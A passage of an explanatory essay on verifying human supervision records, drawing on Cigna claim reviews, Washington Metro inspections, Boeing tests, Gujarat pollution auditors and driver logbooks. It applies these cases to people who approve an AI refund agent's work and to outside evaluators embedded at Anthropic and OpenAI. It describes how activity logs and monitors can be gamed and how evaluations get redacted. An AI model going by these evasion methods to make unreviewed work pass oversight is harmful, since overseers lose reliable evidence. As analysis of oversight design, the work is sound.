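Former employees and an internal spreadsheet revealed the speed of the reviews. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had handled, and one doctor had refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At five minutes each, these would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, but at 1.2 seconds each they took about 40 hours. Anyone who compared the scorecard with the working hours in those two months could have worked out that she hadn't read the files.

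Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews happen after treatment, no patient loses care. A congressional committee later asked the company for documents. Patients also sued, and The Hospitalist reports that they accused Cigna of failing to conduct the thorough review that California's insurance rules require.

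Later outcomes would have been a weak check here, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that patients in the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mainly older people, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. Patients therefore overturned about 16 of every 100 refusals, but the 80 or so that nobody appealed were not necessarily right. These figures concern a different kind of decision, so they don't give an error rate for the 1.2-second reviews.

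### Identical measurements at the Washington Metro

On 29 July 2016, a Washington Metro train derailed near East Falls Church station, where the wooden ties under the rails had rotted. WTOP's *Metro track inspectors copied old reports at site of derailment* (2016) describes inspection reports that repeated an identical note of 15 deteriorating ties 34 times in 2015 and 15 times in 2016. Some recorded track measurements had not changed since 2011, although passing trains normally shift the rails a little. Metro's rules required an inspection every two weeks, but the records showed only about one a month (WTOP, 2016).

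Metro concluded that its staff had falsified records. In December its general manager announced disciplinary measures involving 28 people, nearly half of the track inspection department (Wiedefeld, 2016, *GM/CEO statement before Metro Board Safety Committee*). Metro had fired 16 inspectors and five supervisors by late January, according to ENR's *DC Metro Sacks More Inspectors*.

Almost two years later, an arbitration panel ruled in the first of the dismissed workers' cases and rejected Metro's explanation. WTOP's *Metro track inspector fired over ‘falsified’ reports wins job back* (2018) describes a practice dating from the 1970s. Inspectors changed a measurement on the monthly form only if the new one differed by at least an eighth of an inch, and Metro gave them forms with the old figures already typed in. The panel found that Metro had scapegoated the worker for doing what it had taught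 him, and it found no evidence that the inspection crews had failed to do their assigned tasks.

One expert had compared the odds of getting the same precise measurements every month to those of being hit by a meteor. That comparison assumes that inspectors wrote down each new measurement. To judge such a pattern, an auditor needs to compare two probabilities:

strength of the evidence = P(pattern if nobody inspected) ÷ P(pattern if somebody did)

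Under the eighth-of-an-inch rule, an inspector who measured carefully would usually submit the same figures as one who stayed in the depot. Repeated figures are therefore almost as likely from an honest inspector as from a dishonest one, so they provide almost no evidence of fraud.

Some of Metro's suspicions still had a basis. One inspector admitted that crews skipped some inspections when it rained or when they had too much work. Another said that he sometimes had more switches to inspect than he could reach in the time. Metro could have found this warning sign by comparing assignments with the length of a shift.

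The repeated note about the ties was roughly correct. Federal investigators found that 16 of the 18 ties near the derailment broke the safety standards, according to Progressive Railroading (2016). Inspectors had been reporting the defect for at least 18 months, but apparently nobody compared one month's form with the next. A program that flagged repeated wording in 2015 could have prevented the derailment if someone had then checked the ties instead of starting disciplinary proceedings.

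Metro stopped typing old measurements into the forms. In December 2018 it settled most of the remaining cases and agreed to take most of the workers back, according to WTOP's *More fired track inspectors blamed for ‘falsified’ reports get jobs back* (2018). The settlement also introduced dismissal for a first falsified report.

In July 2026, Metro staff told investigators of another derailment that they were concerned about the condition of the same crossover. The regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, sent its own inspector to walk the track (*Track Inspection, East Falls Church interlocking*, 2026). The inspector found five defects, including an unsecured bolt in a switch, but none that required a formal corrective action plan. A repair crew first fitted a bolt of the wrong size. The commission confirmed the final repair from Metro's work order, so even this independent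 inspection relied on Metro's records for its last step.

### Boeing's missing tests

In April 2024 a worker at Boeing's South Carolina factory noticed an irregularity in a required test of the join between a 787's wings and body. The test checks bonding and grounding, the electrical connections between parts of the aircraft. The worker told his manager, and Boeing discovered that several people had recorded the test as complete without performing it. Johnson (2024), in *Boeing faces new FAA probe*, reports that Boeing informed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which opened an investigation.

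Boeing said the aircraft faced no immediate safety problem and praised the worker for speaking up. The FAA told NPR that the company was reinspecting every 787 still in production and had to prepare a plan for those already flying (Michigan Public, 2024). The FAA does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. Boeing had faced similar accusations before. *Falsified papers, sloppy work led FAA to fine Boeing in 2015* (Gates, 2017) reports that documents behind a $12 million settlement that year describe falsified paperwork at the company and its suppliers.

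An auditor in an office could easily have missed the false test records, since a completed form looks the same whether or not the test took place. A poor electrical connection might also go unnoticed for years, so waiting for faults to appear would expose the false records too late. Boeing could get better evidence if the test instrument stored every reading with the time and the aircraft's number. A worker could still cheat by taking all the readings at one good connection, but that would be more work than filling in a form.

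Like the Boeing worker, a colleague at the next desk in the shop may see what the log doesn't show, such as the supervisor clearing forty refunds in a minute. That colleague needs to be able to report it to someone other than the manager who wants the queue empty.

### When supervisors know what the software measures

A supervisor who knows that the software times her reviews can leave a request open during a four-minute phone call, and the log will record a four-minute review. If the software also requires mouse movement, a cheap device can provide it. Checking for identical wording is also becoming a less reliable way to detect skipped reviews, because a language model can write forty different reasons for forty refunds that nobody has examined.

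The ratio from the Metro case shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose a careful supervisor opens the photograph in 99 per cent of cases and a careless one in 20 per cent. Once the careless supervisor learns that the shop checks, she opens 95 per cent of the photographs but still doesn't look at them.

| Evidence in the log | Before she knows | After she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph opened | 5 times as likely from the careful supervisor | About equally likely from either |
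| Photograph not opened | 80 times as likely from the careless supervisor | 5 times as likely from the careless supervisor |

A record showing that a supervisor opened a photograph is now almost worthless as evidence that she reviewed it. An approval still deserves attention if the photograph was never opened, because she can't compare a photograph with an order without seeing it. The shop can therefore keep using activity data to find doubtful approvals and choose entries to audit, but it should not count an entry as a real review just because the data looks normal.

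New York's subway had the same difficulty with its track inspectors. After reports of debris falling onto cars below the elevated tracks, an 11-month investigation caught seven inspectors skipping inspections, according to Roads & Bridges' *Investigation finds NYC Transit track inspectors skipped inspections, falsified reports* (2021). Their supervisors had relied on hourly phone calls, which an inspector could make from anywhere. Inspectors now have to photograph each station they pass. The photograph shows that an inspector was at the station, but they could take it from the platform without examining the track beyond it.

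The shop could ask for something that depends on the contents of the file, so that the supervisor can't pass the test by leaving a window open. In one case out of twenty, chosen at random, she would have to type the model number visible on the kettle before she could approve the refund. She might still overlook that the number belongs to a different kettle, so the shop would need planted errors to find out how well she checks.

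### Privacy and false accusations

The New York inspector general's office considered tracking the inspectors' work phones the easiest solution, but a 2018 agreement with the workers prohibited GPS monitoring. Photographs at stations were a compromise, since they reveal much less than GPS tracking about where a person goes during the day but are easier to cheat.

Webcams, keystroke logs and continuous screen recordings are the most intrusive ways to monitor a supervisor at a desk. They would capture her messages to her doctor along with her refund reviews, and add little to what the shop can learn from the case itself. The shop needs to know when a request appeared, which of the request's files she opened and when she decided. It should tell her that it collects this information and let her see her own data and correct mistakes, such as a shift swap that never reached the roster.

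Even a fairly accurate warning produces many false alarms when false entries are rare. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the shop's 300 weekly entries are false, and the software flags 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the honest ones. In an average week it would flag about one false entry and six honest ones. If the manager treated every flag as proof of dishonesty, he would be wrong about six times out of seven.

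Such mistakes can do serious harm. In the Metro case, a union official told WTOP that some of the dismissed workers had lost their homes or cars during almost two years of challenging their dismissals. A flag should lead first to a blind re-review of the refund and a conversation with the supervisor. A supervisor who learns that an honest explanation is enough to settle an innocent case also has less reason to make her activity data look normal.

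### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for logs and human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Under Articles 19 and 26, companies that supply or use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A shop that relies on older entries to decide whether to give an agent more autonomy would need to keep them longer.

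Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a person by matching faces in camera footage. The log must identify the people who verified the result. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. None of these articles explicitly requires a tamper-evident log, or data showing how long those people looked at the match.

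These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services
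- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties.

The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. The shop's software for checking the supervisor might, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the shop used an AI model to score her attention from her clicks and reading times, that model could need its own log and human overseer from December 2027.

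## What supervisors and companies gain from a clean record

A supervisor who knows what the software measures can make careless work look careful. Whether she does depends on what she gains and what she risks. The same goes for the companies that run AI agents, which usually have more money at stake.

### Who gains from which mistake

A company gains when its agent earns promotion, because supervisors cost money and make customers wait. Suppose a physician in Utah needs four minutes to review a prescription renewal carefully, and her time costs $150 an hour. Each review then costs $10, but Doctronic charges patients only $4 per renewal. The company would lose money on every renewal until the third phase, when physicians review only 5 to 10 per cent of them. Doctronic also employs the physicians whose decisions bring that phase closer.

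A company can also gain from how it classifies an event. If a patient's rash is between moderate and severe, Nolla saves money by calling it moderate, because a severe event would require physicians to go back to reviewing every case. Nolla might not do this, but the incentive is a good reason to let someone outside the company classify the rash.

Supervisors gain time. The shop's supervisor who ticks forty boxes on a Friday afternoon can go home at five. Cigna's monthly scorecards are the clearest example of pressure to work fast, although the company denies that its doctors skipped the files. Most of the 2026 evidence on AI agents concerns people without a quota, such as the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* who approve requests by default, probably to get on with their own work.

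A supervisor has a reason to want the agent promoted if she expects the shop to give her more interesting work afterwards, since promotion frees her from a dull queue. If she expects to lose her job, she can keep it a little longer by rejecting good refunds. Under the shop's rule, five unjustified rejections in 200 are enough to delay the promotion.

The approval experiments from 2026 can't show how often supervisors fault an agent to protect their jobs, because the volunteers and paid testers in them had no job to lose if the agent did well. In Utah, second physicians sided with the agent on about two thirds of the renewals that the first physicians had questioned. The first physicians may have been protecting their work, or they may just have been cautious.

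Opposite distortions can cancel out in a supervisor's rejection rate. Suppose a shop's agent gets 5 per cent of refunds wrong. The supervisor catches half of those and also rejects 2.5 per cent of the good refunds, so she rejects 4.9 per cent overall, close to the agent's true error rate. But the shop still pays half of the bad refunds and refuses nearly as many good ones.

### When careful review pays

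Economists would compare what care costs the supervisor with what she can expect to lose without it. Suppose careful review costs her *c* per case, an auditor checks a share *a* of the cases, an audit catches carelessness with probability *q*, and the penalty is *F*. Care pays when:

*a* × *q* × *F* > *c*

If *c* is $10, *a* is 5 per cent and *q* is 80 per cent, the penalty must exceed $250. It could be a fine, the loss of a bonus of that value, or the loss of a job that she values much more highly.

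The difficult quantity is *q*, the chance that an audit of a case catches carelessness. An auditor might catch it 80 per cent of the time if the log shows that the supervisor never opened the photograph. An auditor who only decides the case again will catch it much less often, because most careless approvals are right. If the supervisor approves everything and the auditor recognises 80 per cent of the wrong refunds he checks, *q* is only 80 per cent of the share of refunds that are wrong.

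| How the auditor catches carelessness | *q* | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| From activity data, in 80% of careless reviews | 80% | $250 |
| By deciding the case again, if the agent is wrong 10% of the time | 8% | $2,500 |
| By deciding the case again, if the agent is wrong 2% of the time | 1.6% | $12,500 |

A better agent makes careless supervision less risky for the supervisor. No shop could impose a $12,500 penalty for one mistaken refund, and activity data stops being useful once the supervisor learns to open photographs without looking at them.

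Planted errors help because approving one is always a mistake. If the shop plants errors in 3 per cent of the queue, a supervisor who approves everything misses them all, while a careful one might miss a quarter. Checking carefully therefore lowers her chance of missing a plant by 2.25 percentage points per case, and a penalty of about $444 per missed plant would make the effort worthwhile. But at 1,200 refunds a month, a careful supervisor would still lose about $4,000 a month in penalties, even though she was doing her job properly.

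Judging her on many plants at once would be fairer. Out of 100, the careful supervisor misses about 25 and the careless one misses all 100, so the shop could set the limit at 50 and hardly ever punish the wrong person.

The shop can also lower *c*, which is often cheaper than raising the penalty. The shop creates much of the cost of care by setting a quota that leaves 20 seconds for each refund. If it gave her enough paid time to bring her cost per case down to $2, a penalty of $50 would be enough in the original example.

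Penalties affect only what a supervisor chooses to do. A fine can get her to open the photograph, but noticing that the kettle is different isn't a choice. If her mind has wandered, a fine would probably help little more than urging did in the vigilance experiments.

### Why some carelessness survives

Auditors have incentives too. Audits are expensive, so an auditor who keeps finding nothing will be tempted to do fewer of them. Game theorists study this situation with inspection games, which they developed in the 1960s to analyse arms-control agreements.

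If the auditor checks every case, the supervisor always takes care and the audits find nothing. If the auditor then stops checking, the supervisor can safely stop taking care, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, where neither gains by changing course alone, the auditor checks some cases and the supervisor is careless in some, with both acting unpredictably.

Suppose the penalty is $500, each audit costs the auditor $20, and catching carelessness is worth $500 to him. The supervisor has no reason to prefer care to carelessness when the audit rate is:

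*a* = *c* ÷ (*q* × *F*) = 10 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 2.5%

If *k* is the cost of an audit and *G* is what a discovery is worth to the auditor, he has no reason to prefer auditing to staying at his desk when the share of careless reviews is:

*x* = *k* ÷ (*q* × *G*) = 20 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 5%

The penalty doesn't appear in the second formula. If the shop doubles it to $1,000, the auditor needs to check only 1.25 per cent of cases, but the supervisor is still careless in 5 per cent. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989. To reduce carelessness, the shop has to make audits cheaper or more accurate, or give the auditor more reason to find carelessness. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the share of careless cases.

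The shop can avoid this problem if it can commit to stick to a set audit rate. At 3 per cent, a careless review costs the supervisor $12 on average, more than the $10 she saves, so she should always take care. The audits would then find no carelessness, and a manager would eventually propose cutting them. The shop could protect the commitment by having software draw the cases and putting the audit budget under someone who doesn't answer to that manager.

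The shop should commit only to the audit rate and choose cases at random, because the penalty gives the supervisor no reason to take care with a case she knows the auditor will skip.

This assumes that the auditor wants to find carelessness. If the company that hired him would rather he found nothing, *G* may be zero or negative, and no penalty on the supervisor will help.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

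Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

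The control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the treatment plants, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent staff repeated a random fifth of the measurements soon afterwards, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

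The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

In the treatment group, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more truthfully about the treatment plants, where the arrangement rewarded them for accuracy, so incompetence can't explain the false readings.

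The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Gujarat's regulator could impose heavy penalties on serious polluters, so an honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up. An honest audit of the shop's refunds would likewise improve them only if someone acted on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. This matters to a shop that wants to copy only the cheapest one. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove an auditor's reason to please the plant, but with only those changes he could still collect the fee and invent the readings without visiting. The back-checks add the risk of being caught, and they covered one measurement in five, a much higher rate than the audits in the earlier examples.

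The cluster of readings just below the limit also suggests a simple test for promotion records. The shop's rule allows four corrections in 200 refunds. If its agents average four, about 20 of every 100 blocks of 200 refunds should have exactly four corrections by chance, and about 16 should have exactly five. A company with 40 blocks at four and only two at five should have to explain why. The test needs records from many blocks, so it would suit a regulator or a large operator better than one shop. It also can't identify which entries are false.

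### Nurses and exempt days in Rajasthan

An experiment in the neighbouring state of Rajasthan began just as well and then failed. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an attempt to get government nurses to come to work at rural health centres. A nongovernmental organisation recorded their attendance, and the local health administration promised to punish the worst absentees.

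At first nurses' attendance rose sharply. But the health administration let them claim more and more "exempt days", on which an absence didn't count against them. Eighteen months after the scheme began, it had no effect. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, concludes that such incentives quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them.

The weak point in the Rajasthan scheme was enforcement rather than the record. The nongovernmental organisation had no reason to flatter the nurses, but the scheme left penalties to the administration that had tolerated absence in the first place, and its officials had little interest in getting nurses to work. The Gujarat experiment, by contrast, paid auditors with money the plants did not control.

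The deterrence condition shows how quickly exemptions do damage. If a manager excuses a share *h* of the carelessness that audits uncover, care pays only when:

*a* × *q* × *F* × (1 − *h*) > *c*

With a penalty of $300 and the earlier audit figures, a careless supervisor loses $12 on average, just over the $10 that careful review costs her. If the manager excuses half of the cases, the expected penalty falls to $6, and careless review becomes cheaper for her than careful review even though the written policy hasn't changed.

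Some exemptions are fair, such as when the photographs failed to load all morning or a new supervisor had no training. The shop could let the manager waive the supervisor's penalty but treat the affected refunds as unreviewed, so that they don't count towards the agent's promotion. The manager then couldn't help the agent get promoted by granting exemptions. Somebody outside his team should also see how many he grants.

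In Rajasthan, no more patients came even while more nurses were coming to work. J-PAL reports an average of between 0.46 and 0.9 patients in a centre at any given time, fewer than two years earlier. Rewarding supervisors for minutes on screen could likewise lead them to spend longer on reviews without catching more errors.

### Penalties that lead people to hide mistakes

A heavy penalty can also keep mistakes out of the record. Suppose the supervisor approves a refund and later realises that the photograph showed a different kettle. With the original figures, staying silent gives her a 4 per cent chance of losing $250, which is an expected loss of $10. If she admits the mistake, she loses the full $250. If money were all she cared about, she would admit it only if the penalty for doing so was less than $10.

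Raising the penalty to compensate for weak audits makes this worse. If the shop needs a penalty of $12,500 because audits rarely catch anything, her expected loss from silence is still $10, but being honest now costs her 50 times as much.

Fear of managers appears to keep some errors out of hospital records. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found that nursing teams with more approachable managers reported more medication errors. She attributes this largely to nurses' greater willingness to report errors on those teams. A hospital that ranked its teams by reported errors might therefore have penalized the most honest ones.

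The US aviation system protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the fine or licence suspension for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone who has committed another violation in the past five years.

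These limits are needed because, under a general amnesty, the supervisor could approve forty refunds unread and escape any penalty by saying so. The shop should forgive her for looking at the photograph and misjudging it, but not for ticking "photograph checked" when she hadn't opened it. Metro makes a similar distinction by dismissing employees for a first falsified report, but that rule works only if everyone knows what counts as falsification.

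It also matters who receives the report. Pilots report to NASA, which has no power to suspend their licences. In the shop, reports should go to the auditor, because the manager wants the agent promoted. The auditor would add the mistake to the refund's entry as a later outcome, where it counts against the agent, and leave the supervisor's name out of anything he sends to the manager.

Protected reports can't replace audits. They may reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant, such as an agent confusing two models of kettle, but they don't show how common it is. If reports double in a month, the agents may have made more mistakes, or supervisors may have reported them more honestly.

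### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, outside evaluators began working inside two of the largest AI companies to assess their models and safety practices. The evaluators' position resembles the shop auditor's, and the companies have much to gain from a favourable report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Its six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which it takes to mean owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially.

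Anthropic more or less admits that its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture doesn't meet that standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a pool or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. The arrangement is close to the one in Gujarat's control group, except that the two companies also have a larger business relationship.

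In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its agreement in unusual detail.

| | Who chose the evaluator | Who pays | Who can limit what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standard yet for what it must report |
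| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No payment from Anthropic, which supplies free use of its models | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto a report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | No payment from OpenAI, which covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

One of METR's first reports under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result in its title, and adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the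 evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers.

METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was left out. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much as a manager has to trust the supervisor if the photographs are missing from the log.

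*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was an earlier review with weaker terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had fewer secrets to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator with little access may write nothing that the company would want to remove.

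METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR is unlikely to have published this if it mainly wanted to please its host.

OpenAI's terms offer similar protection with more conditions. Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months, and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it treats the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

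Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo privately that reviewers approve alerts without reading them, Apollo would need logs or tests to support the claim. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often. But the rule still makes it harder to use reports like the one that exposed Boeing's missing tests.

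OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers consider the pilot far more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, since it has to ask OpenAI for anything beyond the agreed material. It will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's role as closer to contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

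Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. The two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position knows it might not be invited back after a harsh report. Gujarat's auditors in the treatment group didn't have this worry, because no plant could choose or drop them.

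A shared fund could pay evaluators and assign them to companies. With so few qualified organisations, the assignment wouldn't be very random, but a company could no longer pick the evaluator it expected to be most lenient. Back-checks would be harder to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so two honest teams might disagree about it. The board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so at least one other body can compare the evidence with the published report, but that committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's own board. A second outside team with the same access could examine the redacted evidence and publish whether it reached the same conclusion, without revealing the evidence.

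## What graduated driver licensing shows about logged supervision

Driver licensing has dealt with the same problem for much longer than the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, who have been at work for only a few months. In many places, teenagers must log hours of practice with an adult in the car, and the adult who signs the log is usually a parent who also wants the licence granted. Researchers have asked teenagers and parents how honest their logs were, put cameras in their cars, and compared practice with later crashes.

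### Three stages and a logbook

Graduated driver licensing gives new drivers freedom in three stages. A learner may drive only with an experienced adult beside her. In the middle stage, which Americans call intermediate and Australians call provisional, she may drive alone but with limits, typically on late-night driving and passengers. The last stage is a full licence.

Queensland has used this system since 2007. *Review of Queensland's Learner Driver Program* (Newstead, Gao and Rampollard, 2025) describes its rules. A learner under 25 must hold the learner licence for a year and log at least 100 hours of supervised driving. Ten hours with a professional instructor count as thirty, so a learner who takes them needs only 80 hours in the car. The learner must also pass an online hazard recognition test and then a road test. The provisional stage has two parts, P1 and P2, with fewer restrictions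 in P2.

New South Wales requires 120 hours of supervised driving and Maryland requires 60. In both places, as in Queensland and Virginia, a parent or guardian signs the logbook and the learner submits it before the driving test, according to Ehsani, Weast and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Smartphone Application Be Used to Measure Practice Driving Behavior*. Foss, Masten and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Supervised Driving Requirements in Graduated Driver Licensing Programs*, found that 45 states and the District of Columbia required practice hours, most often 50. Few if any besides Maryland collected a log, and the rest generally relied on a parent's word that the practice had taken place.

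### Honest parents and padded logs

Bates, Watson and King (2014) surveyed parents in Queensland and New South Wales for *Parental Perceptions of the Learner Driver Log Book System*. A large majority believed that their own child's logbook was accurate, but the parents generally rated the system as only moderately effective at measuring practice. Bates and colleagues suggest that parents may have thought other families were less careful than their own, or that the system was too easy to misuse.

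Learners' own reports are less reassuring. Scott-Parker (2012), in *A Comprehensive Investigation of the Risky Driving Behaviour of Young Novice Drivers*, surveyed 1,170 young drivers in Queensland. Most said they had submitted accurate logbooks, but many may not have. Ehsani and colleagues cite a paper from the same research, Scott-Parker, Bates and colleagues' *The impact of changes to the graduated driver licensing program in Queensland* (2011), as finding that some learners admitted rounding up their hours and some admitted inventing trips.

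The highest figure comes from the car insurer Budget Direct, whose *learner drivers admit to falsifying logbooks* reports a survey of 968 Australians in which nearly 40 per cent of 18- to 27-year-olds admitted false entries. But 60 per cent of all respondents had qualified without having to keep a logbook, and it is unclear whether the insurer excluded them when calculating the figure. If it didn't, the share among people who kept a logbook would be higher. The figure also doesn't show how much anyone falsified, because a learner who invented one trip in a hundred would count the same as one who invented half of them.

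Parents and learners can both give researchers sincere answers about a log that is wrong. Suppose a learner who needs 100 hours of practice makes 150 drives of 35 minutes and records each as 40 minutes. Her log shows 100 hours, but she has driven for 87.5, an eighth less than required. Her father remembers the drives, so he signs the log and would call it accurate in a survey, while she might admit to rounding up.

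A parent may also sign for drives that the other parent supervised, and he may fill in two weeks of entries from memory. He has a reason not to check the log closely, since a teenager with a licence no longer needs a lift to school. The shop's supervisor is in much the same position if she glances at a photograph and ticks "photograph checked".

Checks before the driving test mainly catch clumsy falsification. LTrent's *Why You Shouldn't Fake Your Logbook Hours*, a driving school's blog post, explains that examiners review dates, odometer readings and supervisors' details. A learner with false entries may have to wait up to six weeks to take the test. But if a learner adds five minutes to a real drive, the date and supervisor are still genuine and the odometer reading will look fine.

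Most practice drives leave no outside record to compare with the log, but a study from surgery gives some idea of what such a comparison can reveal. *Evaluation of a surgical task sharing training programme's logbook system* describes how researchers in Sierra Leone checked 3,169 logbook entries by 35 trainees and graduates against hospital records. About 62 per cent matched, another 10 per cent nearly matched, and in about 27 per cent the trainee had reported more than the hospital records supported. But the trainees had also failed to log about a fifth of the procedures that the researchers checked in the hospital's files. Someone who only wanted to look experienced would not leave out real operations, so careless record-keeping probably explains part of the mismatch.

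### What apps and cameras revealed

Queensland introduced an electronic logbook in May 2016. Newstead and colleagues removed logs that could not be right before they used the data. Some showed learners driving for 10,000 hours or more, averaging over 143 kilometres an hour, or still logging practice after they had their provisional licences. Only 5 per cent of the records failed these and similar checks, but this is weak evidence that the rest were accurate, because an invented 45-minute drive at a normal speed would pass every check. The researchers could not verify the hours.

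Most learners in the Queensland data had recorded just over 100 hours. This cluster can be explained without fraud, because learners don't have to keep logging once they reach the requirement, and the app may have stopped counting at 100. In Gujarat, by contrast, a cluster of pollution readings just inside the legal limit was a sign of fraud.

Ehsani and colleagues assigned 147 Maryland families to log practice driving in a phone app and 131 to use the state's paper logbook. Every month, they asked the parents how much their teenager had driven in the previous week. Over six months, the two groups reported similar amounts of practice.

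For families with the app, the researchers also compared the number of trips parents reported with the number the app recorded. The two matched exactly in about 31 per cent of comparisons and were within two trips of each other in about 73 per cent. Two trips is a generous margin, since families reported an average of only 2.5 a week. On average, parents reported about one more trip a week than the app recorded.

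This doesn't prove that parents exaggerate, because the app recorded a drive only if somebody pressed a button at the start and end, and 23 teenagers never recorded one. The researchers also compared the app with survey answers, not with a log that a family would submit to get a licence, so the experiment can't show whether apps reduce falsification. It does show that memory is unreliable even when nobody has a reason to lie. In 8 per cent of their answers, parents reported some hours of practice but no trips.

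In *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure*, Klauer, Hua and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 82 Virginia teenagers, whose cars carried four cameras during the learner stage and the first year of driving alone. The recordings don't depend on anyone's memory. Virginia requires 45 hours of supervised practice, but many of the 82 never reached that, according to *New study*, Virginia Tech's summary of the research. The teenagers who practised more averaged 52.7 hours, and those who practised less averaged 17.

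Some parents in Virginia therefore presumably signed for practice that didn't happen. The cameras would have missed drives in another car, such as a grandparent's, which may explain part of the shortfall. But families who agree to months of filming are probably keener than most, so families without cameras may well practise less. *Factors Influencing Learner Permit Duration*, which also studied filmed learners in Virginia, describes them as highly motivated and likely to have more involved parents than the average teenager.

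### Do the hours make safer drivers?

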